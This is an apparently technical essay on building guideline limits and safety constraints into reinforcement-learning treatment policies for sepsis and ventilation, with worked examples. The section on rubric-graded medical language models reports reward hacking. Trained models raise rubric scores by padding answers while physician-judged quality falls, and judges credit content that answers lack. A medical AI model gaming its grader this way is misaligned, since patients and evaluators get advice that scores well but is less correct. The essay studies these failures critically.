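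"We suggest" does not specify how much of a patient's chance of survival a doctor should give up to follow the advice, so the policy's designer has to decide. In an invented example, a 50-year-old with septic shock has a blood pressure of 60 mmHg, and the policy can choose among three doses of norepinephrine. The chance of survival falls slightly as the dose rises, because the drug can also cause harm, such as an abnormal heart rhythm.

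| Dose (µg/kg/min) | Expected pressure | Shortfall from 65 mmHg | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.10 | 60 mmHg | 5 | 81.0% |
| Middle, 0.20 | 63 mmHg | 2 | 80.5% |
| High, 0.35 | 66 mmHg | 0 | 79.0% |

A policy that maximises estimated survival chooses the low dose, and one that always meets the target chooses the high dose.

### A weighted penalty

The simplest encoding subtracts a penalty for each mmHg of shortfall. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated survival after dose $a$, in percentage points, and $m$ is the expected pressure, the policy maximises

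$$Q(s,a) - w\,\max(0,\; 65 - m)$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.1, the low dose scores highest, at 81 − 0.5 = 80.5. The middle dose scores highest with a weight of 0.5, at 79.5, and the high dose with a weight of 1, at 79. The preferred dose changes from low to middle at a weight of 0.17 and from middle to high at 0.75. No trial has measured how many points of survival one mmHg is worth, so the designer has little basis for choosing a weight above or below either threshold. Festor and colleagues had the same difficulty when they set their penalty for unsafe decisions.

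A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. If the middle dose had an estimated survival of 79.6%, no weight would select it, because the weight would have to be above 0.47 for it to beat the low dose and below 0.3 for it to beat the high one. A doctor might still prefer the middle dose because it avoids both the lowest pressure and the highest dose.

If the guideline states an exception, the designer can write it into the formula. For a 70-year-old, replacing 65 with 60 reduces all three shortfalls to zero, so the policy chooses the low dose whatever weight the shortfalls are given. That weight is then needed only for exceptions that nobody has written down.

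### A constraint with slack

A designer can instead keep the target as a constraint and let the policy miss it by an amount $\xi$, called the slack, at a price of $\rho$ per mmHg:

$$\max_{a,\,\xi}\; Q(s,a) - \rho\,\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \ge 65 - \xi, \quad 0 \le \xi \le \xi_{\max}$$

Without the cap $\xi_{\max}$, this formulation is equivalent to the weighted penalty, because the policy always uses exactly as much slack as the shortfall. A cap of 3 mmHg rules out the low dose, however good its estimated survival. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy now selects the middle dose, whereas the plain penalty selected the low one.

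Like any hard floor on blood pressure, the cap can be impossible to meet. A small penalty on slack also lets the policy use the slack for every patient at every hour, which turns a target of 65 with exceptions into a target of 62. The designer can prevent this by also limiting the average slack, for example to 0.5 mmHg per patient. The policy then has to reserve exceptions for the patients with the largest estimated gains. Some of those gains will be estimation errors, since the largest estimates are the most likely to be too high.

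### A strict order of priorities

A strict, or lexicographic, order ranks goals without setting how much of one is worth giving up for another. The policy finds the treatments that are best for the most important goal, then uses the next goal only to choose among them. If the blood-pressure target comes first, the policy picks the high dose, even if that dose would cut survival by 20 percentage points. If survival comes first, the target matters only when two doses have exactly equal survival estimates, which almost never happens.

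Most practical versions therefore add a tolerance $\delta$. The policy keeps every treatment whose estimated survival is close to the best,

$$A_\delta(s) = \{a : Q(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \delta\}$$

and picks the one among them with the smallest shortfall. A tolerance of 1 point keeps the low and middle doses and selects the middle one. A tolerance of 2 points keeps all three and selects the high one.

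A tolerance is the most survival that the policy may give up at one decision to follow the guideline, so doctors can discuss it more easily than a weight. But these losses can add up, and over 14 decisions a tolerance of 1 point could lower survival by up to 14 points. Limiting the total loss to 1 point would require a tolerance of about 0.07 points at each decision, which is far smaller than the errors in any estimate made from hospital records.

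### A set of near-equivalent treatments

The computer can show the doctor the whole set $A_\delta(s)$ instead of choosing from it. With a tolerance of 1 point, the doctor would see 0.10 and 0.20 µg/kg/min. This fits a conditional recommendation well, because the doctor may know of a reason for an exception that is missing from the record. For example, a patient who has had high blood pressure for years may need a pressure above the target, and a patient with a fragile heart rhythm may need a lower dose.

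The set is useful only if the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish between doses. A difference of half a point between two doses is smaller than the chance variation in the AI Clinician's predicted mortality, so it may be noise. The usual value of a dose also assumes that every later choice will be the best one. If the doctor is free to choose anything in the set, a cautious designer calculates each value as if the doctor will always pick the worst option in it, which makes the set narrower but safer. A tolerance of 2 points is too wide to help the doctor choose, because the set then contains all three doses.

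### Scores learned from comparisons

Doctors may be unable to say what one mmHg is worth but still be able to say which of two treatments they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model converts such comparisons into scores. If options $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a doctor prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

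Suppose 73 of 100 doctors prefer the middle dose to the high one, and 60 of 100 prefer it to the low one. The middle dose then scores about 1.0 more than the high dose and 0.4 more than the low dose. So the low dose must score about 0.6 more than the high dose, which predicts that 64% of doctors would prefer the low dose to the high one. If only 45% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. This can happen when doctors judge one pair mainly by blood pressure and another by the risks of the drug.

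The model's score differences also reflect how much doctors agree rather than how much the choice matters. A mild preference shared by 95% of doctors produces a larger score difference than a life-or-death choice on which they split 70 to 30. The model cannot represent an absolute rule either. If every doctor rejects a treatment, the best-fitting score is minus infinity, but training stops at a finite score that other benefits can outweigh.

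### Preferences from discharge summaries

Collecting enough comparisons from doctors is expensive. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* derives them from discharge summaries, which doctors write anyway. A language model rated the patient's course in the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays, from 1 for death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline to 5 for survival with a good recovery. Three clinicians independently rated 150 of the summaries. Their ratings matched the model's about as closely as they matched one another's (weighted kappa of 0.910 with the model and 0.917 among the clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement).

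The researchers then trained a reward function to score each four-hour treatment decision, so that a higher-rated course of treatment would have a higher total score than a lower-rated one. A pair of courses rated 5 and 1 counts four times as much in training as a pair rated 5 and 4, and a pair counts for less if the summaries contain little about sepsis.

The learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward based on survival alone. It correlated more strongly with days alive and free of organ support (0.48 against 0.38) and with the patient's condition at discharge (0.59 against 0.41), but slightly less strongly with mortality (−0.57 against −0.64). The team also trained a policy on each reward. Patients whose doctors had dosed close to a policy's recommendations had lower mortality, by about the same amount for both policies, but the link with faster recovery was stronger for the policy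 trained on the learned reward. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

The study describes these as associations, not effects of treatment. Caution is needed because each comparison is between two patients, not two treatments for the same patient. Sicker patients have worse courses and receive more drugs, so training can produce a reward that penalises drugs as if they were harmful. The learned reward did consistently penalise higher doses in less sick patients, but the comparisons can't show whether this reflects good medicine or this bias. When testing the policies, the study adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but this removes only part of the problem.

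The reward also has no term for the 65 mmHg target. A pressure of 60 lowers the reward only if patients with that pressure tended to have worse summaries. The reward for each decision is between −1 and 1, so one dangerous dose lowers the total reward by at most 2 points, and up to 17 other decisions in the 72-hour record can make up for it.

### Why reward shaping cannot express a preference

Reward shaping, the use of intermediate rewards, might seem another way to encode a guideline. However, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward

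$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a whole course of treatment, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. It depends only on the patient's starting state, so no treatment can change it.

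Suppose the potential is minus the shortfall from 65 mmHg, and there is no discounting. One patient goes from 60 to 66, falls back to 63, and then leaves intensive care. The shaping terms are +5, −2 and +2, for a total of 5. Another patient stays at 60 until the end and earns 0, 0 and +5, also a total of 5. The first patient's reward arrives earlier, which can speed up learning because a dose that raises blood pressure looks promising at once instead of after 90 days.

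In the example with three doses, survival alone favours the low one, and no potential can change that. A designer who wants the policy to give up some survival to reach a pressure of 65 needs a different kind of term, such as a point for every hour at or above the target. That term changes the choice, but it can also reward longer stays in intensive care. A patient who spends ten days there at a normal pressure earns 240 points, while one who recovers in five days earns 120.

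Some medical rewards resemble potential-based shaping but still affect which treatments are preferred. One comparison reward in the discharge-summary study includes the change in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, from each block to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up to the last score minus the first. Because the last score is not fixed at zero, this term favours treatments that leave the patient with less organ failure at the end, regardless of how long the organs were failing before then. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a supplement to a ventilation study, also rewards relative changes, in oxygen uptake and carbon dioxide removal, to avoid setting the same target for patients who differ widely.

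### A filter and shaping compared in ventilation

A mechanical ventilator can injure the lungs with breaths that are too large or too forceful, so guidelines limit its settings. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024) tests two ways to build such guidelines into a policy. Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues translated the guidelines into rules by hand. They used the rules about ventilator settings to filter out forbidden actions, and turned the rules describing a desirable patient condition into shaping rewards.

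The team trained the policies on MIMIC-III records, with 90-day survival as the main goal. They applied the filter to some policies only after learning, and to others also while they were learning the value of each setting. They compared the results with an unfiltered policy, the clinicians' own decisions and a policy that imitated the clinicians. Each learned policy had two versions, one that always picked the best setting and one that chose at random among good ones.

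Both uses of the filter made safe actions more likely than under the unfiltered policy, with a limited loss of estimated reward. In the team's patient model, the filtered policies still had lower expected mortality than the clinicians' policy. The shaping rewards had no positive effect.

Den Hengst and colleagues measured safety as the probability of an action that the guideline allows, so the gain in safety follows from the design. The effect on performance is more informative, because a filter could have removed the settings that gave the policy its advantage. But the estimate of that effect is uncertain because few recorded treatments matched the learned policies closely enough to contribute much to it, especially for the versions that always pick the best setting.

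The null result for shaping has several possible explanations. If the shaping terms were potential-based, they would leave the best policy unchanged, and much of their usual benefit comes from guiding exploration, which isn't possible when training on old records. Other kinds of terms could have changed the policy without improving it. The study supports using a filter to enforce rules about settings, but it gives no evidence that shaping works for goals about the patient's condition.

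### Putting the goals in the main reward

Other ventilation studies include the patient's condition in the goal. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) added a reward for improving vital signs to one for 90-day survival. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *IntelliLung* that combined rewards like this are hard to balance. They trained policies for six ventilator settings on data from 12,572 patients from Europe and the United States.

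At every hour, their policy earns a range reward for keeping seven measurements within limits that clinicians chose:

$$r_{\text{range}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i \le p_i \le b_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a measurement, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its limits, and the bracket equals 1 if the measurement is within them and 0 otherwise. Mean arterial pressure has limits of 60 and 109 mmHg and a weight of 1, out of a total weight of 12.

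In the norepinephrine example, the range reward would give the same score to blood pressures of 60, 63 and 66, since all lie within these limits. It would also give the same score to 59 and 30, since each loses one twelfth. An hour with a blood pressure of 40 and everything else in range scores 11/12. An hour whose only fault is a blood oxygen pressure of 82 mmHg, just over the limit of 80, scores 10/12, though the patient with low blood pressure is in far more danger. Three of the seven measurements describe oxygen in the blood, and together have half of the total weight.

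The policy also receives a reward based on *ventilator-free days*, the days in the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. A patient who comes off after five days and survives has 25 such days out of 30. One who comes off after five days and dies on day ten has five, the same as a patient who survives after 25 days on the ventilator, though many doctors would not consider those two outcomes equal.

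Because Yousuf and colleagues give this reward at every hour of ventilation, the undiscounted total increases with longer ventilation up to day 15. Five days give 5 × 25 = 125 units, while 15 days give 15 × 15 = 225. A penalty of 1 per hour works against this incentive, and in their results higher values were associated with shorter episodes (a correlation of −0.33).

Their comparison with a survival reward shows that a weighted sum can fail badly when one term is much larger than another. They combined the range reward, which encodes the clinicians' limits and is worth at most 1 per hour, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. The range reward was then too small to matter, and the learned values had almost no correlation with time in range (0.04). With ventilator-free days in place of survival, the correlation was 0.37.

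The 2026 version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, selected the reward by multi-objective optimisation, which compares how well each candidate reward serves several goals at once. It reports a more even balance between the clinical goals. Doctors do not always want an even balance, since some goals matter more than others. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may still propose unsafe settings that appear in the records, and they plan to add ventilation guidelines.

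### Rubrics for medical language models

A language model that recommends treatment in ordinary text has no fixed list of actions to filter or score, so developers often grade its answers with a *rubric*. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "advises calling an ambulance", each worth positive or negative points. A second language model, called the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets.

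The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and draws on 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The same survey reports that models' worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and that emergencies were among their weak points. OpenAI said at the launch that its latest models outperformed doctors on the test (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*).

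Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks from clinicians' work. In about a third of its cases, physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail. The best system, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than answers written by specialists with unlimited time and web access.

Rubrics can also supply the reward in training. The usual formula adds up the points and divides by the most an answer could earn:

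$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. This is a weighted penalty, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a rubric on septic shock has ten useful points worth 5 each and deducts 10 for a vasopressor dose above the maximum. An answer that makes all ten points and recommends ten times the maximum dose scores 40/50, or 80%. An answer with a safe dose that leaves out three of the points scores 70%.

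*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training exploits this weakness. Training a small language model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

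The researchers also edited answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming one more specific item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless rewording produced. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

Rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes more than they penalise what it should leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 8.6% went to checking that statements were correct or that unwanted content was absent. On HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. After training with an accurate judge, three leading language models preferred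 the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct.

A judge can also credit an answer for something it doesn't contain. With a cheaper judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, *vacuous credit*, in which the judge gives a high score to an answer that lacks the required information or action. For example, an answer that states the target of 65 mmHg but recommends no treatment might still get credit for treating low blood pressure.

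Some newer methods make the scoring stricter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets every one in the group:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ of group $I_k$. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups themselves still add up, so a good score on one can make up for a dangerous failure in another.

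Better criteria help only with hazards that someone has thought of. Physicians' time is expensive, so *ConRub-Med* (2026) has three language models propose criteria and keeps those that all three support. Two medical experts rated these criteria as more relevant than those from a single model. But if any one of the models omits a maximum dose, the final rubric will omit it too.

Most of these results come from small models judged by other language models, so they don't show how often leading medical systems give dangerous advice, but they help explain why a high rubric score can't replace a dose limit. The score is an average over criteria and test cases, while a limit has to hold for every patient. In simulated diabetes care, Luo (2025) found that language models sometimes dosed insulin as well as or better than reinforcement learning policies, but also confused units and chose unsafe doses.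 The thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, lists these errors as important limits on clinical use. In a safer system, the language model would enter the drug, dose and unit in separate fields, and a conventional program would check them against the maximum dose before anyone saw the advice.

### Does following a guideline lead to better outcomes?

Researchers often count a policy's agreement with guidelines as evidence that it is safe, but the strength of this evidence depends on how well each recommendation is supported. Randomised trials support giving small breaths to patients with acutely injured lungs, so a ventilation policy that follows this rule probably prevents deaths. Many recommendations for sepsis have much weaker support.

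Guidelines also change. The adult edition of the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines has 129 statements, 46 of them new (European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released*, 2026). According to CHEST Physician, 44 carry over from 2021. The panel now "suggests" norepinephrine as the first vasopressor instead of "recommending" it (Guideline Central, 2026). A policy that always starts with norepinephrine has the same effect on patients as before, but it now follows a conditional recommendation instead of the strong one from 2021.

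The new pressure range for older patients is a more serious case. The panel's analysis of trials in patients aged 65 or over linked lower targets to lower mortality. If that is right, a policy with a hard floor of 65 mmHg for everyone would have matched the 2021 edition and harmed some older patients. ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes the new edition as a move away from rigid protocols towards targets for the individual patient. Such targets are also harder to turn into a fixed rule.

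Hospital records can make a guideline look more effective than it is. Suppose a guideline has no effect. Doctors follow it for 900 ordinary patients, of whom 20% die, and depart from it for 100 patients with complications, of whom 50% die. The guideline then appears to reduce mortality from 50% to 20%, only because doctors made exceptions for the sickest patients. A policy trained on these records could learn to follow the guideline in the cases where doctors had good reason not to.

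Agreement with guidelines is still worth measuring because evaluators can check it at every decision, whereas a rare harm may never show up in survival figures. An unexplained departure from a strong recommendation is a good reason for a doctor to review the case. Evaluators should count departures from conditional recommendations separately, because some of them are correct. Designers can also store each recommendation's edition, strength and certainty with its weight or limit, so that the hospital can find and change the affected rules when the guideline panel revises its advice.

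## What changes when a policy learns only from past patient records?

To apply a limit on what happens to the patient, such as a minimum oxygen level, a computer has to estimate each treatment's effects from the records. These estimates are poor for treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, and training tends to select treatments whose estimates are too favorable.

### Why rare treatments look better than they are

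Suppose a treatment causes a serious complication in 10% of patients of a certain kind, but only four such patients in the records received it. There is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four had the complication, which would make the estimated complication rate zero. If no similar patient received the treatment, researchers call it *out-of-distribution*, but a neural network still produces an estimate by extrapolating from other patients and doses.

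Optimisation makes these errors worse. Suppose a state has 25 possible treatments, each with a true survival rate of 80% and ten recorded patients. The chance that all ten survived is only 11% for any one treatment, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the 25 is 94%. The computer then picks that treatment and predicts 100% survival, although the true rate is 80%.

Adding a constraint does not solve the problem, because the computer uses the same few patients to estimate how often each treatment causes harm. Suppose there are 25 treatments with ten recorded patients each, every treatment causes a complication in 10% of patients, and the limit is 5%. A treatment passes only if none of its ten patients had the complication. Each treatment has a 35% chance of this, so about nine of the 25 pass although none should.

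The errors also spread, because the value of a treatment depends on the best value available in the next state. One overestimate makes every treatment that leads to that state look better too. A policy that learns only from fixed records cannot try the overrated treatment, see a bad result and correct the estimate. Nambiar and colleagues point out that most studies of treatment policies still use methods that perform poorly when they cannot collect new data.

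### Confounding

More records reduce chance errors, but they do not remove *confounding*, which occurs when something, such as the severity of illness, influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose a computer puts 200 patients in the same state because its data do not distinguish the 100 with severe shock from the 100 with mild shock. A high vasopressor dose lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and leaves it at 10% in mild ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones.

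| Dose | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 10 | 32 + 1 = 33 | 37% |
| Low | 20 | 90 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 17% |

The high dose helps some patients and harms none, yet the recorded mortality of patients who received it is more than twice as high. A policy trained on these records would learn to avoid the high dose.

Confounding can also make a dangerous treatment look safe. Suppose doctors give a large volume of fluid only to patients whose hearts looked strong on a bedside ultrasound, and the database doesn't include the scan. Fluid collects in the lungs of 2% of these patients, so the treatment appears to meet a 5% safety limit. If 40% of all patients have weak hearts, and the same volume would harm 30% of those, a policy that gave it to everyone would harm about 13%. A check for rare treatments would not flag this one, because the records may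 contain thousands of examples of it.

### Staying close to recorded treatments

The simplest defence is to forbid unfamiliar treatments. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* considers only treatments that doctors gave at least a set fraction as often as the most common one for similar patients. With a cutoff of 30%, if half of similar patients received the most common dose, the policy can choose only doses that at least 15% received. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) recommends this method to keep the computer from estimating the value of treatments absent from the data.

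*Conservative Q-learning* forbids nothing. For each recorded state $s$ and the treatment $a_D$ that the doctor gave, it adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_D)\Big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of treatments in general and raising the value of the recorded one. If doctors gave a standard dose to 98 of 100 similar patients and a high dose to two, and both doses start with equal values, training lowers the value of the high dose and raises that of the standard dose. The values stop changing when the ordinary training error, which measures how well they fit the recorded results, balances the penalty.

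A designer who wants a cautious estimate of the cost of rare treatments has to raise it, rather than lower it as for a reward, because a lower cost would make those treatments look safe.

Conservative Q-learning also takes a lot of computing. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* proposes an alternative that needs less. The method measures how far each pair of state and treatment is from its nearest neighbours in the data and subtracts a penalty from the reward for isolated pairs. It calculates the penalties once, before training. On simulated robot tasks with unstable data, the same algorithm scored more than 18 points higher with the penalty than without it.

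All these methods judge one treatment at a time, but a series of ordinary treatments can put a patient in a condition the records do not cover. A litre of fluid over four hours is a familiar dose, but a patient who receives that dose every four hours for two days has had 12 litres, and few recorded patients may be in that condition. Yan, Shen and colleagues make this their main objection to conservative Q-learning in the conference slides for *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*.

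### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

Yan and colleagues presented a method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that first builds a model of how patients respond to treatment. The model predicts what will happen to a patient after a given dose by finding the most similar cases in the records and using their next states. The policy can then train on simulated patients.

Next, a classifier called the *guardian* learns which pairs of state and treatment are familiar. In the theoretical version, it finds the smallest region with a polynomial boundary that contains all but a chosen share of the recorded pairs. Finding this region takes too long with more than about 50,000 pairs, so for sepsis the team estimated how dense the records are around each pair and classed the share with the lowest density as unfamiliar.

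The classifier's output becomes a cost $\hat g$, which is 1 for an unfamiliar pair and 0 for a familiar one. The designer adds other costs $c_j$ for breaches of physiological limits. In the sepsis study, the limits were a minimum oxygen saturation of 92% and a minimum urine output of 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The task is then a constrained Markov decision process in the patient model, with a separate limit on the expected discounted total of each cost, including $\hat g$. Constrained Policy Optimization solves it by improving the policy in small steps meant to keep the average costs within their limits.

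Because the simulation follows the patient from block to block, reaching an unfamiliar state counts against the policy, as does choosing an unfamiliar dose. If the expected number of unfamiliar state-dose pairs per patient, without discounting, is at most 0.05, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of patients encounter any. All the limits apply to averages in the patient model, so none is a hard constraint on a real patient.

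### What the theorems promise

The main theorem applies to patients' true responses, not just those the model predicts. If the designer tightens each cost limit by enough to cover the estimation errors, the policy will meet the original limits, and its reward will be close to the best that the data can support. This holds with probability at least $1 - 2\beta - 4\delta$, where $\beta$ is the allowed chance of leaving the familiar region and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a statistical error. If both are 5%, the probability is at least 70%.

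The theorem assumes that the probability of each outcome changes smoothly with the patient's state and the dose, and that the records cover every part of the familiar region to some minimum density. Yan and colleagues call the minimum density assumption strong in general, but reasonable for this problem. The proof also treats the outcomes recorded after a dose as effects of that dose, which assumes no confounding by anything missing from the state.

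The required margin can be enormous. One part of it covers what happens after the first $H$ decisions, when the policy may leave the familiar region:

$$\varepsilon_H = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single decision. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and 20 decisions, about as many as each patient's record contains, this is $8{,}178\,c_{\max}$. The largest possible total cost is only $100\,c_{\max}$. Subtracting that margin from any meaningful cost limit gives a negative number, which no policy can satisfy. The problem remains at a discount factor of 0.9, where the margin is $12\,c_{\max}$ and the largest total is $10\,c_{\max}$.

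### Can 13 samples define familiar treatment?

The preprint also states how many samples $N$ the classifier needs to stay inside the truly familiar region with probability $1-\delta$:

$$N > \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c - \alpha)}}$$

The gap $\alpha_c - \alpha$ is the share of recorded pairs that the classifier may leave out minus the share that the ideal region leaves out. With 95% confidence and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 12.2, so 13 samples would be enough.

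This cannot be right, because the sepsis study describes each pair with 13 patient features and two doses, which makes each pair a point in 15 dimensions. Thirteen points always lie in a flat slice of at most 12 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. The smallest region around them therefore has no volume, and almost every new patient would fall outside it.

The error is a misplaced square. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, and arrives at a failure probability of at most $e^{-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2}$. The theorem gives it as $e^{-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}$, with the square on $N$ instead of the gap. The proof's version leads to

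$$N > \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha_c - \alpha)^2}$$

which is about 15,000 samples for the same confidence and gap. These samples must be independent, but several decisions about one patient are not. The study trained on 60% of 18,923 intensive-care stays, or about 11,400, so counting one sample per stay falls somewhat short. A gap of 0.0115 instead of 0.01 would make up the difference.

The proof has a more serious gap that more samples would not close. It shows that the learned region is probably no larger than the ideal one, then concludes that it lies inside the ideal one, but a smaller region can still extend outside a larger one. The bound is for the polynomial classifier, whereas the sepsis experiment used the density estimate. The published abstract and slides claim guarantees of safety and near-optimality without giving a sample size.

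None of this means that the classifier fails in practice. It means that the case for the method has to come from experiments.

### The sepsis experiment

Yan and colleagues tested the method on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour blocks, with fluid and vasopressor doses treated as continuous. They compared policies with and without the classifier. In the table, a decision counts as matching the doctor's if the two doses are within a set distance of each other. The fluid figures appear to be in millilitres.

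| Policy | Decisions that match the doctors' | Average change in fluid between blocks | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 648 | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 543 | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with classifier | 91% | 151 | 5.5% |
| Patient model with physiological limits only | 0.004% | 49,200 | Undefined |
| Patient model with classifier only | 57% | 985 | 2.3% |
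| Patient model with both (the full method) | 55% | 647 | 1.4% |

The policy with physiological limits but no classifier is the clearest example of optimisation exploiting errors. It changed the fluid dose by an average of 49 litres from one block to the next, more than all the water in an adult's body. In the patient model, it still produced fewer unsafe oxygen and urine readings than the doctors did. The model's records contained no such doses, so it could not predict that they would kill the patient. A limit on predicted physiology therefore gives little protection without a check that the prediction is reliable or a ceiling on the dose.

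With the classifier added, the changes in fluid were almost the same size as the doctors'. Low oxygen readings were 50% less common than under the doctors' care and low urine readings 20% less common, but many breaches remained. Estimated mortality fell 78%, from 6.32% to 1.38%, and average reward rose 51%.

### Why these figures are not outcomes

No patient received a dose from this policy. In the 78% figure, a death means that a simulated patient reached a "dead" state in a nearest-neighbour model within about three days. The policy was trained in the same kind of model, and the test model used all the records, including those used for training. An error that made a treatment look good in training would probably make it look good in the test too. The standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across five runs does not include errors that all the runs share.

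The state also leaves out blood pressure and lactate. The team kept ten measurements that correlated with organ failure. Blood pressure was not among them, perhaps because doctors hold it near its target with the same drugs that the policy is supposed to choose. Doctors set vasopressor doses largely by blood pressure, so leaving it out is a serious source of confounding. A patient at 50 mmHg and another at 80 can have the same recorded state. The classifier cannot detect the problem because the records include both high doses and no dose for patients with those features.

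The 51% rise in reward is hard to interpret clinically. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, where a higher score means more organ failure. An improvement from 3 to 2 adds 0.17 to the reward, while an improvement from 12 to 8 adds only 0.04. The policy therefore gains the most reward by helping patients who are already fairly well.

A related method for weaning patients off mechanical heart pumps has a similar limitation. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* reports a 28% higher reward than other offline methods, but evaluates its policies in a learned simulation of the circulation, or "digital twin".

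### Familiar treatment is not always safe

Staying close to recorded practice limits unknown harm, but it also limits improvement. When the team added the classifier to conservative Q-learning, agreement with doctors rose from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%. For Nambiar and colleagues' variant, estimated mortality rose from 4.8% to 5.2%. These increases may reflect a real loss of benefit, or the model may have underestimated mortality in unfamiliar states when the classifier was absent. The simulation cannot show which explanation is right. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes both dangers, since policies in unfamiliar situations may either break their limits or become too cautious.

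A strict classifier can rule out the correct treatment for the patients who most need help. It measures how common each combination of patient and treatment is in the records, so every treatment may count as unfamiliar for a patient with a rare condition. A drug that reached the market after the records ended can never count as familiar, however well it performed in trials.

The opposite mistake is to treat common practice as proof of safety. Yan and colleagues argue that doctors' individual decisions are mostly safe, even if their long-term strategy could be better. But the classifier, like a limit inferred from doctors' decisions, accepts any harmful habit that is common in the records, such as the extra fluid in Festor and colleagues' scenario D. Nambiar and colleagues warn that suboptimal examples can dominate medical records. Many drugs that damage the kidneys are also routine in intensive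 care. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes a system that advises against the riskiest of these drugs when its value estimates are low, but such a system can only be as good as those estimates.

Physiological limits can catch some harmful habits, but the sepsis study limited only oxygen and urine output. A policy could meet both limits on average and still leave low blood pressure untreated.

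A hospital could use the classifier as a warning instead of a constraint. When a recommendation falls outside the familiar region, the computer could withhold it and show the doctor the most similar past patients, with their doses and outcomes. The doctor could then judge whether those patients were similar in the ways that matter, including ways the database does not record.

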